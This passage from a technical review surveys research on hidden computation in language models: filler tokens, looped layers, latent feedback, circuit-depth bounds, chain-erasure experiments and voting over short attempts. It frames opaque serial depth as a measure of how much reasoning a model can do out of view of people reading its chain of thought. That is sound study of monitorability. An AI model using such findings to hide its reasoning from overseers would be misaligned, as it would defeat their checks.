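Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, gave an early demonstration that a transformer can learn to compute over filler tokens, in this case dots. In their main task, the model reads a list of digit pairs and decides whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in both digit positions. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With twelve entries, there are 220 ways to choose three but only 66 ways to choose two. Each choice of two can have its own dot, where one layer adds the two entries and the next looks for a third that completes the sum, without using any other dot's result.

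A four-layer network with 34 million weights reached 100% accuracy with filler dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only because its training also included written chains that listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order. Chains in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning, did not teach it to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues point out that such steps are incompatible with the parallel structure of filler.

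Six months earlier, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had trained a language model with a billion weights on ordinary web text with pause tokens inserted at random. When they also used pauses in fine-tuning, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but its score on the word problems of GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning brought smaller gains on some tasks and lowered the GSM8K score.

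### Filler in recent large models

Commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler, as Wei and colleagues' earlier experiment with dots would suggest. More recent models benefit without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. The paper reports similar effects in two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

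Brauer and colleagues found the largest gain from filler on small systems of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these when it answered at once and 61% with filler. Because each value depends on the one before (51, 102, 81, 243, 164), this gain could count against the claim that filler adds no serial steps. The researchers therefore examined where the values appear inside the network. When DeepSeek V3 answers at once, the values form in order at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the late ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order of layers, but at positions spread across the dots. When the model writes out its steps, each value appears just before the place where the model writes it. The dots evidently help the model carry out a calculation for which it already had enough layers.

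The dots also have to come after the question. Each position has access only to the text before it, so dots that come before the question cannot be used to process it, and Brauer and colleagues found that they did not help. Kimi K2.5, a later reasoning model, improved even when it wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 46% when it counted to 25. These forward passes run one after another, but each produces a token that contains no information about the equations, so the serial computation is no deeper than in a single pass.

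Some of the benefit of filler may have little to do with working on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found that filler produced gains of up to 13 points. The gain varied with the kind of filler, the task and the model. Qwen3-235B gained from every kind of filler when it counted variables and from none on nested arithmetic. When it multiplied without examples in the prompt, filler still helped after the experimenters blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, so the filler cannot have done any of the multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler shifted the model's attention or changed the positions of later tokens.

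*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests, with smaller models gaining more than larger ones. Many of the questions test knowledge, so the gains are weak evidence of extra reasoning.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block's last layer, at every position, back into the block's first layer, and gives an answer only after a set number of rounds. A single layer that squares modulo 101 gets from 3 to 54 in five rounds. If its arithmetic is exact, a million rounds would give the millionth remainder without adding weights.

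*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compared looped networks with ordinary ones of the same total depth. The networks were trained on questions and answers with no written steps. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer got none of the sums right. The same layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, and an ordinary 12-layer network, with 12 times as many weights, got 100%. On chains of arithmetic modulo 7, a single layer scored 24.5%. Its score rose to 52.3% when looped twice, 69.9% when looped four times and 73.2% when looped eight times, which matched an ordinary eight-layer network.

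They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The table gives average scores in percent. The last column covers simple tests of keeping track of variables, such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = a. What is c?"

| Layers × rounds | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Following variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 1 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 × 2 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
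| 4 × 1 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 × 6 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

A four-layer model looped six times was better at tracking variables than a 24-layer model, with a sixth as many layers of weights. On factual recall, it closed only about half of the gap between the four-layer model run once and the 24-layer model. A model needs weights to store facts, but these results suggest that it can do much of its reasoning by using a few weights repeatedly. In models with a four-layer block, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so each doubling of the number of loops added about the same number of points.

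Saunshi and colleagues also prove that loops can reproduce a chain of thought exactly. If a transformer writes m tokens before it stops, a looped version with a few extra layers and slightly longer lists of numbers gives the same result when it receives m blank tokens after the question and runs for m rounds. In each round, attention moves the output at every position one place to the right, and the feed-forward part converts it into the token that the original model would have written. A counter tracks the rounds so that each blank is frozen once it is correct. For the squaring task, the first round fills the first blank with 9, the second fills the next with 81, and the fifth ends with 54. The blanks are ordinary filler tokens, but they can hold a chain here because the loop feeds each round's output into the next.

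In the proof, the loop copies the chain one token per round, but a loop can also use parallel shortcuts. Another theorem in the paper shows that a single layer, looped about log₂ n times, can combine n elements of any finite group, including the group of card shuffles S5. The pairwise method takes the same number of rounds.

### Feeding back a vector in place of a word

Latent-thought models run one pass per step, and each step has to wait for the one before it, as in a written chain of thought. Instead of choosing a word after each pass, they use the network's final hidden state directly as the next input, as in a design that Hao and colleagues published in 2024. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a latent step can pass on much more information than a written one.

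A recent example is the system in Seddik and Fard (2026), *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*. It leaves the language models unchanged and adds small trained links that convert a model's hidden states into inputs for the same model or another one. The links that carry hidden states from one run to the next are normally trained only on whether the final answer is correct. Seddik and Fard found that with this training, the vectors for different questions became too similar and lost information that the equivalent text would have preserved. As in the learning results of Joshi and colleagues, final answers alone were a poor guide to intermediate steps, although for a different reason.

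They therefore added training terms, such as a reward for vectors that lead the next model to the same predictions as the text. Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, these terms raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points when one model worked alone and 3.5 when three worked together. The versions with and without these terms used the same number of latent steps, so the gain came from better content in each step.

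Feedback can also use tokens instead of vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in a chain of abstract tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. Such a chain may look like filler, but if the model picks each token according to what it has computed so far, the chain can carry intermediate results as words do, and so support serial computation.

### Fixed weights and fixed depth

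The table compares five ways for an 80-layer model to reach its answer. All five use the same number of weights, apart from small additions such as links or counters.

| Before it answers, the model | Layer operations in sequence | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing else | 80 | nothing |
| reads 100 dots | 80 | dots |
| writes 100 tokens | 8,080 | the steps |
| runs its layers 100 extra times | 8,080 | nothing |
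| feeds back 100 hidden vectors | 8,080 | nothing |

Li and colleagues' circuit bounds limit what a network can do when the number of layer operations in sequence stays the same however long the question is. They cover the first two rows, and would also cover a looped model that always ran the same number of rounds, but not one whose rounds increase with the length of the question. Fixed weights can't be what determines whether the bounds apply, because the weights stay fixed during use in all five rows.

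Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show what the rounds add, assuming somewhat idealised attention and a single set of weights for inputs of every length n. With polynomial padding and no repeated rounds, a transformer solves exactly the problems in TC0. If the number of rounds can grow in proportion to log n, it can also find routes through a network of one-way roads. If the number can grow as any fixed power of log n, it solves exactly the problems in NC, which have fast parallel methods. It still could not evaluate arbitrary circuits, assuming that NC is smaller than P. Matching a long chain on such problems takes many more rounds, and Saunshi and colleagues' simulation uses one per token of the chain.

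A looped model therefore repeats its serial steps each time someone asks a question, so it has not amortized its chain if amortizing a computation means doing it once, in training. It may even do more computation than a model that writes its steps down. With a question of 500 tokens and a chain of 100, the model that writes can store its earlier work and put each of about 600 positions through the layers once. The looped simulation puts all 600 through in each of 100 rounds, or 60,000 in total, unless the software skips the frozen ones.

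Some researchers use "internalized" more broadly. Baherwani and colleagues discuss both Deng and colleagues' staged deletion, which leaves no extra steps, and Hao and colleagues' hidden-state feedback under the heading of implicit and internalized reasoning. In this broader sense, a chain counts as absorbed once the model stops generating its tokens. This usage suits people who read chains of thought to check what a model is doing, because both methods remove the text. Opaque serial depth, the measure used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, counts steps between readable tokens for the same reason. A defender of the broad use could add that training has put the procedure into the weights, and that the rounds of feedback only carry it out.

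But the weights of a model that writes its steps also contain the procedure, which the model carries out by writing tokens. If that were enough to count as absorption, every chain of thought that a trained model can produce would already be absorbed, and Huang and colleagues' contrast with best-of-N sampling would lose its meaning. They write that serial computation cannot be amortized, so a model that performs the same serial computation without writing it down is not a counterexample.

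Absorption in this sense can be partial, and one can measure it by counting the passes that must run in sequence before the answer begins. Staged deletion cut this number from 247 to one when GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers. LoRi replaces a written solution with five hidden steps. A looped model that reproduces a chain token by token does not reduce the number of sequential passes.

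## How much current models can do without a written chain

The circuit bounds show that a network with a fixed number of layers must fail at an inherently serial task once the input is long enough, but they don't show how long that is. If it is longer than any input people use, the bounds make no practical difference to large models. We can calculate how much serial work a given network has room for in a single pass, or measure what models get right when they may not write anything first, but the two approaches give very different numbers.

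### The depth of a particular network

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* describes how to calculate how much serial computation a model can do between readable tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rewrite a network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one. The network's depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out a giant lookup table. In a language model, a path ends at every readable token, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between such tokens.

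The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies relu, which takes two levels of gates. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (one level), adds the products in pairs (two levels) and applies relu (one level). The output unit does the same without relu, so it takes three levels. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

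Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on that circuit's depth from the operations the network performs. The table gives their results for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
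| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published by Redwood Research, uses slightly different rules for the gates and gives a rough formula for any standard transformer:

layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

D is the embedding size, and both logarithms are rounded up. For an 80-layer model with an embedding size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, while doubling the length of the text adds only 80. No open-weight model that writes a chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and such models have not become much deeper in recent years. The Redwood researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth,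 although they think public evidence about OpenAI's latest model, Astra, is consistent with a deeper architecture.

Other designs can be far deeper. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a model that feeds back hidden vectors, total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of hidden steps, so 100 steps would increase the 80-layer model's depth from 6,880 to 688,000.

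A depth of 6,880 is an upper limit on the number of reasoning steps a model can take in one pass. Many of the levels only add up long lists of numbers, and training may not have taught the network to use the rest for the task at hand, so experiments are needed to find out how many steps the model actually takes.

### A limit on accuracy without the chain

The worst-case bounds of Li and colleagues guarantee only that a network gets some questions wrong, so it could still reach 99.9% accuracy. *Ceiling of a Task* instead bounds accuracy on randomly drawn questions. It defines a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on such questions.

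When a list of instructions is drawn from all 120 shuffles of five cards, a random guess at their combined effect is right 1 time in 120. Each shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, and counting the odd shuffles shows whether the combined shuffle is odd or even. A TC0 circuit can do this count, which rules out half the candidates and raises the accuracy ceiling to 1 in 60. If the list is drawn only from the 60 even shuffles, a set called A5, the combined shuffle is always even, so the count gives no information. The ceiling is then the 1 in 60 expected from guessing, up to a term that vanishes as the list gets longer.

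This result assumes a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. The proof disguises any given list as a random one. Suppose a shallow circuit did better than guessing on random lists. To combine two shuffles g₁ and g₂, one picks random shuffles h₀, h₁ and h₂ and gives the circuit the pair "undo h₀, then g₁, then h₁" and "undo h₁, then g₂, then h₂". The two h₁ moves cancel, so the combined effect of g₁ and g₂ is easy to recover from the result. The disguised pair is completely random, so the circuit does as well on it as on any random list. Repeating this many times in parallel, with fresh random shuffles each time, gives the right answer. A shallow circuit could therefore solve every list, which contradicts the stronger conjecture.

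Three theorems follow, and they apply however the model was trained. First, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if the model's chain is replaced with text that a shallow procedure wrote without reading the chain, such as filler or a repetition of the question. Writing the replacement and answering from it take a constant number of passes in total. Second, if a shallow procedure imitates the model's chains, its output must differ from them by at least the model's advantage over the ceiling. For a model that is right 90% of the time on A5, that difference is at least about 88 points on a scale where 0 means identical chains and 100 means chains that never coincide. Third, a single pass can read the answer from the finished chain, because the model itself does so. A fixed number of hidden steps, such as LoRi's five, counts as shallow in these theorems. Like the older bounds, the ceiling applies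 only to sufficiently long lists.

### Small networks on four sets of 60 or 120 elements

The researchers trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on four tasks to see where the limits take effect. One group of networks learned to write the running result after every element. Another group answered in one pass but received the running results as labels during training, as in the hint condition of Li and colleagues. The table shows approximate accuracy in percent for four-layer networks on lists of 128 elements.

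| Elements to combine | Guessing | Ceiling | One pass | With chain | Chain erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers modulo 60 | 1.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Even shuffles of four cards, plus a number modulo 5 | 1.7 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 1.7 |
| All shuffles of five cards (S5) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Even shuffles of five cards (A5) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 |

On A5, the results match the theorem closely. Networks with a chain were perfect at every length up to 128, and when the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer didn't change this. Networks trained with three versions of this method on lists of 32 elements scored 71% to 80% with their chains and at most 1.9% without.

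But the networks' accuracy also fell to chance on the first two tasks, where the ceiling is 100%. A network that has learned to read its answer from the chain fails without one, even if the task doesn't require a chain. A drop in accuracy after the chain is erased is therefore weak evidence that a task is serial.

On the second task, the one-pass networks identified the answer's group of four almost perfectly, then guessed among the four. A shallow circuit can pick the right answer from the four, but training did not find it. Networks trained only on final answers learned nothing on any of the four tasks, including adding eight numbers modulo 60.

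On A5, a two-layer network tracked the running result for about 8 elements, a four-layer network for about 30 and an eight-layer network for about 110. An eight-layer network can hardly perform 110 steps one after another, so it must combine many elements in parallel, although *Ceiling of a Task* presents these figures as the number of sequential steps a pass can perform. The number of elements grew nearly fourfold each time the number of layers doubled, which is faster than if every layer added a fixed number. It still grew more slowly than the pairwise method allows, since 128 elements need only seven rounds with that method.

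Another experiment is also better evidence about training than about depth. Four-layer networks were trained to write only every second, fourth or eighth running result, and so on, and none did better than guessing. Writing every second result requires combining only two new elements with the previous result in each pass. One-pass networks with the same number of layers combined about 30 elements, so four layers are enough for this task. The researchers conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain half as long as the list also grows with the input, and it failed.

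### Erasing the chains of open-weight reasoning models

The same study tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, on the A5 task. The prompt described an object that starts in an orientation such as "Upright-North" and listed rotations to apply. For each rotation, it included a table of the result for every orientation, so each step was a single lookup. The models could think for up to 2,048 tokens.

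With its chain, Qwen3-32B found the final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations, 29% after eight and 4% after sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, no model scored above 3% on A5 at any length. A model the size of Qwen3-32B should have enough layers for four lookups, so the circuit bound is unlikely to explain why it failed at four rotations without a chain.

The control tasks support this. On addition modulo 60, described in the same words, Qwen3-32B scored 60% with its chain and 1% with filler after four steps. The researchers had expected almost no drop on tasks with a shallow solution, and they report that they were wrong. The models stepped through all the tasks in the same way and didn't use the shortcuts. Accuracy with a chain also fell on the control tasks as the lists grew, so the decline on A5 is hard to attribute to its serial structure.

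The researchers replaced the math chains of Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with filler. This lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, with the largest model scoring highest. On the harder AIME competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. The highest achievable score on either benchmark is unknown. Some of the remaining accuracy on MATH-500 may come from remembered answers, because the problems are public and the experiment didn't control for memorization.

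Partial erasure shows when the answer enters the chain. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME problems, the figures are percentages:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Kept part already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 75 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The model could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark, because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. These results are consistent with the theorem that the answer must be readable from the finished chain. However, the models were trained to rely on chains, so the results don't show what they could learn to do without one.

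### Questions that link two facts

Some two-step questions require only recall, not arithmetic. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can recall the year and then the host. But if it often saw Johansson and the United States mentioned together in training, it might give the right answer without recalling the year. To avoid this shortcut, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

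Invented facts are a stricter control because they cannot have appeared in earlier text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on such facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two of them without writing out a step, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Both networks have enough layers for two lookups, so the obstacle seems more likely to be where the models stored the facts, or the small number of contexts in which the facts had appeared.

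Models also do poorly when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. Each model had to follow a link to one of three people and then give that person's birth year. Most scored close to 33.3%, the rate for guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

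Larger models have gone further, and Gemini 3 Pro answered some of Ryan Greenblatt's three-fact questions correctly even without filler. Those questions differ from the tests on invented facts in too many ways for the results to show a trend. Scores on real facts are also evidence of hidden steps only to the extent that the test rules out memorized answers.

### Following a path with reasoning switched off

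The number of dependent steps is easier to control in a graph. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used graphs in which several branches of equal length leave one starting point. Suppose one branch runs 7–3–12–5 and another runs 7–9–1–8. The model is given the links in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 8, and must name the first point after 7 on the path to 8. It can trace the path backwards from 8 to 1 to 9. All branches look alike from the start, and the labels are random, so neither local clues nor remembered answers help.

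Xu and colleagues compared the March 2026 model GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to "none", to an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table averages each model's scores over graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A score of 0 means accuracy no better than guessing, and 100 means perfect accuracy.

| Links from start to goal | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o, with examples | GPT-5.4, with examples |
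|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 96 | 93 | 99 |
| 4 | 22 | 86 | 44 | 99 |
| 5 | 1 | 46 | 7 | 82 |
| 6 | −2 | 19 | −3 | 63 |

With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 still did detectably better than chance at seven links but not at eight. Xu and colleagues emphasize how little this maximum has risen, and without examples it rose only from four links to five between the two models. But their criterion understates the progress because it records only whether a model beats chance by a wide statistical margin. It does not reflect the rise from 22 to 86 at four links.

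Fine-tuning on final answers alone raised the maximum to five links for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Models trained on paths of six, seven or eight links never did better than guessing, but models trained on paths of five links could solve some paths of up to eight. The models' layers could evidently carry out these longer searches, even though training on long paths did not teach them to. When fine-tuned models failed on longer paths, they often named a later point on the correct branch, as if they had traced the path backwards and stopped too soon.

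Depth was not the limit for small networks either. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch could follow three links, and versions with 16 or 32 layers did no better. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers followed at least 15 steps in one pass after training on a mixture of short and long searches. In Xu and colleagues' own control experiment, models that used a written chain solved paths of 20 links after only 20 training updates. Training on final answers is therefore a poor way for a model to learn the method, as expected from the learning results.

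### The same count, paid for every time

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested models on a task that needs almost no serial work. A model receives letters one at a time and must output whichever of two target letters occurred more often. The standard version has 40 letters, for example 22 of one target and 18 of the other. A single majority gate could compute the answer, and so could a running difference updated after each letter.

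Seven open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing when they answered directly. Their answers depended mainly on the last few letters and little on the middle of the sequence. When the models could reason after the last letter, they did better and gave the letters nearly equal weight. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the models went back over the letters and wrote out intermediate counts.

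Every model used more reasoning tokens as the number of letters grew, and had to generate them again on every trial. Xue and colleagues contrast this with humans and animals, which put most of the effort for such frequent operations into learning them. The researchers also had the models play ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, answering directly and being told after each game whether they were right. The direct answers got worse, relied more on recent letters and became more confident.

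This is clear evidence that the models had not absorbed counting into their weights, but it doesn't show that models can't. The feedback was given only in the conversation, so it didn't change the weights. Small transformers trained for similar tasks have learned to count in one pass, so a model that has to write out its count every time may just not have been trained to count without doing so.

### Which measurement would separate growth from a fixed limit

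Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at answering without a chain when the number of steps is fixed. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o at every path length tested up to six links, and the largest model kept the most accuracy on MATH-500 after erasure. But a written chain still helps so much that the gap may last. On MATH-500 it added between 52 and 60 points regardless of model size, and it allowed correct answers at 20 links, while direct answers failed at eight. Both can be true, because a model can become much more reliable at five steps and still be unable to do twenty.

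A better measure than either is the number of dependent steps at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. Interpolating from Xu and colleagues' results without examples gives about 3.4 steps for GPT-4o and 4.9 for GPT-5.4, released 19 months later. Two models are too few to tell whether each generation adds a step or two or multiplies the number of steps. If the growth is additive, direct answers will stay far behind chains of thousands of tokens, whereas multiplication would eventually close much of the gap.

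Even a long series of this kind would not show whether the circuit bounds cause the limit. Paths and shuffles both allow shortcuts that need few layers, so a large model could in principle handle very long examples of either. Boolean circuits would make a better test, because researchers can arrange the same number of gates in four levels or in sixty-four. The questions would be equally long and similarly worded, and newly generated circuits would rule out remembered answers. Researchers would have to choose the gates so that no early value settles the result.

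The models would also need training to answer directly, including training on intermediate values, because testing them without a chain they normally rely on would underestimate what their layers can do. If they failed equally on shallow and deep circuits, the cause would be the training or the amount of material. If they solved shallow circuits of any size but failed on circuits with more than a certain number of levels, and only adding layers raised that limit, the likely cause would be the fixed depth of a forward pass.

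## Whether many short attempts can replace one long chain

Training can often absorb best-of-N sampling, but it can absorb only some chains of thought. This difference would matter less if many short attempts could replace one long chain using about the same total compute. A developer could then sample many short attempts, keep the best answers and train the model on them, which would absorb the serial computation indirectly. This works only if a short attempt has a reasonable chance of being right, because selecting from N samples multiplies an answer's probability by at most N.

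Independent attempts are also a weak form of parallel computation, because they don't share intermediate results. When sixteen people combine 32 shuffles in five rounds, they exchange results after every round. Sixteen samples from a language model are combined only at the end, usually by a vote or by choosing the highest-scoring answer. Repeated sampling can therefore fail to solve a problem that has a fast parallel method.

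### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and physical simulation, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They object to reporting a model's computation as a single number, because this treats width and depth as interchangeable. In their Sudoku example, many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently.

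In this argument, a problem is inherently serial if it lies outside NC, the class of problems with fast parallel methods. The argument depends on the conjecture that NC is smaller than P. Composing card shuffles and finding routes count as parallel problems under this definition, even though a network with a fixed number of layers probably can't do either.

Liu and colleagues argue that realistic tasks can contain P-complete problems. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, with eight rules that set a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. It can simulate any computer, so predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete. Idealised billiard balls can also simulate a computer, so the motion of many colliding bodies is just as hard to predict in general. A video model that loses track of an object behind a wall may have to simulate every collision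 since the object disappeared.

These claims are about the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They also say that the hypothesis applies less directly to problems beyond P, where the main obstacle is the total amount of work. This probably includes their own example, Sudoku, which is NP-complete when the board can be any size.

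On absorption into weights, the paper states that a shallow model would need exponentially many weights to solve inherently serial problems, and exponentially large datasets to learn them. The conjecture it assumes implies only that the number of weights must grow faster than any polynomial. The paper also proves that taking steps in sequence does not always add serial power. A diffusion model, which produces an output by removing noise over many successive steps, stays within TC0 if the network that performs each step does, even with infinitely many steps.

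### Finding a connection by vote

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) directly compares one long chain with many short ones. The model is given a list of links between numbered points, in random order, along with a starting point and two targets. Only one target can be reached from the start by following the links, and the model must identify which, so a guess is right half the time.

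A single chain of polynomial length can solve a network-connectivity task that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length provably cannot, assuming that TC0 circuits cannot decide whether two points are connected in a network of two-way links. This assumption is a common conjecture. On some networks, the vote is right barely more than half the time.

The proof turns the vote into one shallow circuit. A chain of constant length adds only a constant number of passes, so a TC0 circuit that receives random bits can imitate one sampled chain. Many copies of this circuit can run in parallel, and a single majority gate combines their answers. A standard argument then replaces the random bits with a fixed set that works for every question of the same length. If the vote did well on every network, the result would be an ordinary TC0 circuit for the two-target task.

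Such a circuit could also determine whether points s and t are connected. One makes two copies of the network, shuffles the labels, starts at s in one copy and offers both copies of t as targets. If s and t are connected, the circuit always picks the t in the copy where it started. Otherwise the two copies look alike, so it picks that t only half the time. Repeated trials can distinguish these cases, which contradicts the conjecture.

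The theorem applies only to chains of constant length, and it rules out only a polynomial number of samples. The task also has the same parallel shortcut as finding routes between towns, so a network whose number of layers grows with log n could answer without a chain. The result shows that one long chain has an advantage over many independent short ones, but it doesn't show that training could never absorb the long chain into the weights.

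### Forty junctions and a trillion attempts

Mirtaheri and colleagues study longer chains with a simplified model of reasoning. In this model, an algorithm can learn about the network only by naming a point and receiving a list of its neighbours. They assume that each step of a chain does about one such lookup.

Suppose that the network consists of two separate paths of 100 points each, and that the start and both targets are endpoints. The algorithm can follow the path from the start and settle the question in 99 lookups. With 49 lookups, it does no better than a coin toss. Each path has 99 links, and a lookup covers at most two positions along the paths, so at least one position remains where the algorithm has seen neither path's link. The two paths could run straight on there or cross over, and both are equally likely. A vote over a million such attempts is still a coin toss. (The result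 depends on voting. If the attempts started at random points and pooled the links they found, enough of them would reveal the whole path.)

The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a second kind of network, the bridge graph. In one example, a route has 40 stretches, each with a short way of 10 links and a long way of 20. The explorer can look up only points it has already found, so the two ways look alike until it has followed one of them for 10 links. The shortest route has 400 links. An attempt limited to 400 lookups reaches the target only if it picks the short way all 40 times, which happens about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. A single attempt that can turn back and try another way needs about 800 lookups on average. In general, if attempts are limited to clearly fewer than 600 lookups, the number of votes required grows exponentially with the number of stretches.

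The argument depends on the assumption that a model does one lookup per step, and Mirtaheri and colleagues say they have no direct theoretical support for it. A model that could follow ten links in one pass would identify the short path at every junction, and the gap would disappear. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 sometimes followed five links without a chain of thought, so real models can look ahead a little.

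### What the trained networks did

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers from scratch on small bridge graphs, where each stretch had a three-link path, a five-link path and a dead end. They used three kinds of chain, with the same number of training tokens for each. The first listed only the shortest path. The second recorded a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, and listed every point in the order the search found it. The third gave the path that the search had found, without the wrong turns. A chain counted as correct only if it showed a path of real links to a target.

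With five stretches, the network trained on full searches was always right. The network trained on routes without wrong turns reached a target 11.2% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes never did. The network trained on shortest routes could not identify the short way at a junction. Across networks of different sizes, its accuracy matched that of choosing at random, which has a one in three chance of being right at the first junction and one in four at each later one, or one in 768 over five stretches.

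Repeated sampling helped as much as the best-of-N formula predicts. In the test with three stretches, each sample has a one in 48 chance of finding the shortest route. If failing to find proof counts as a coin toss, 95% accuracy takes about 110 samples with three stretches and about 1,770 with five. At 16 points per route, the 1,770 samples list about 28,000 points in total, whereas a full search lists at most 51.

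This comparison puts the short chains at a disadvantage, because the networks that produced them were trained to output routes they had no way to find. A fairer version used only the network trained on full searches and cut off its chains at different lengths. Below a certain length, even very large numbers of samples could not make up for the missing steps. For any fixed total number of tokens, one longer chain beat several shorter ones.

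Three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion weights behaved similarly on a bridge graph with two stretches. Without a chain, they guessed. Voting over up to 64 chains helped only once each chain was long enough to beat guessing, which took about 1,000 tokens. The models spent many of those tokens describing their general approach, so this threshold overstates the serial work in the task.

Mirtaheri and colleagues took the network trained on routes without wrong turns and sampled its answers to 500,000 problems with three stretches. They kept the chains that proved their answers and trained the network on them. After four rounds, its accuracy had risen from 21% to 92%, but its chains had grown longer with every round. Some of the chains they kept had backtracked out of a wrong turn, and the network learned to do so regularly. Training on the winners of many short attempts therefore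 gave the network the benefit of selection, but also made it use more serial steps.

### What one answer reveals to the next attempt

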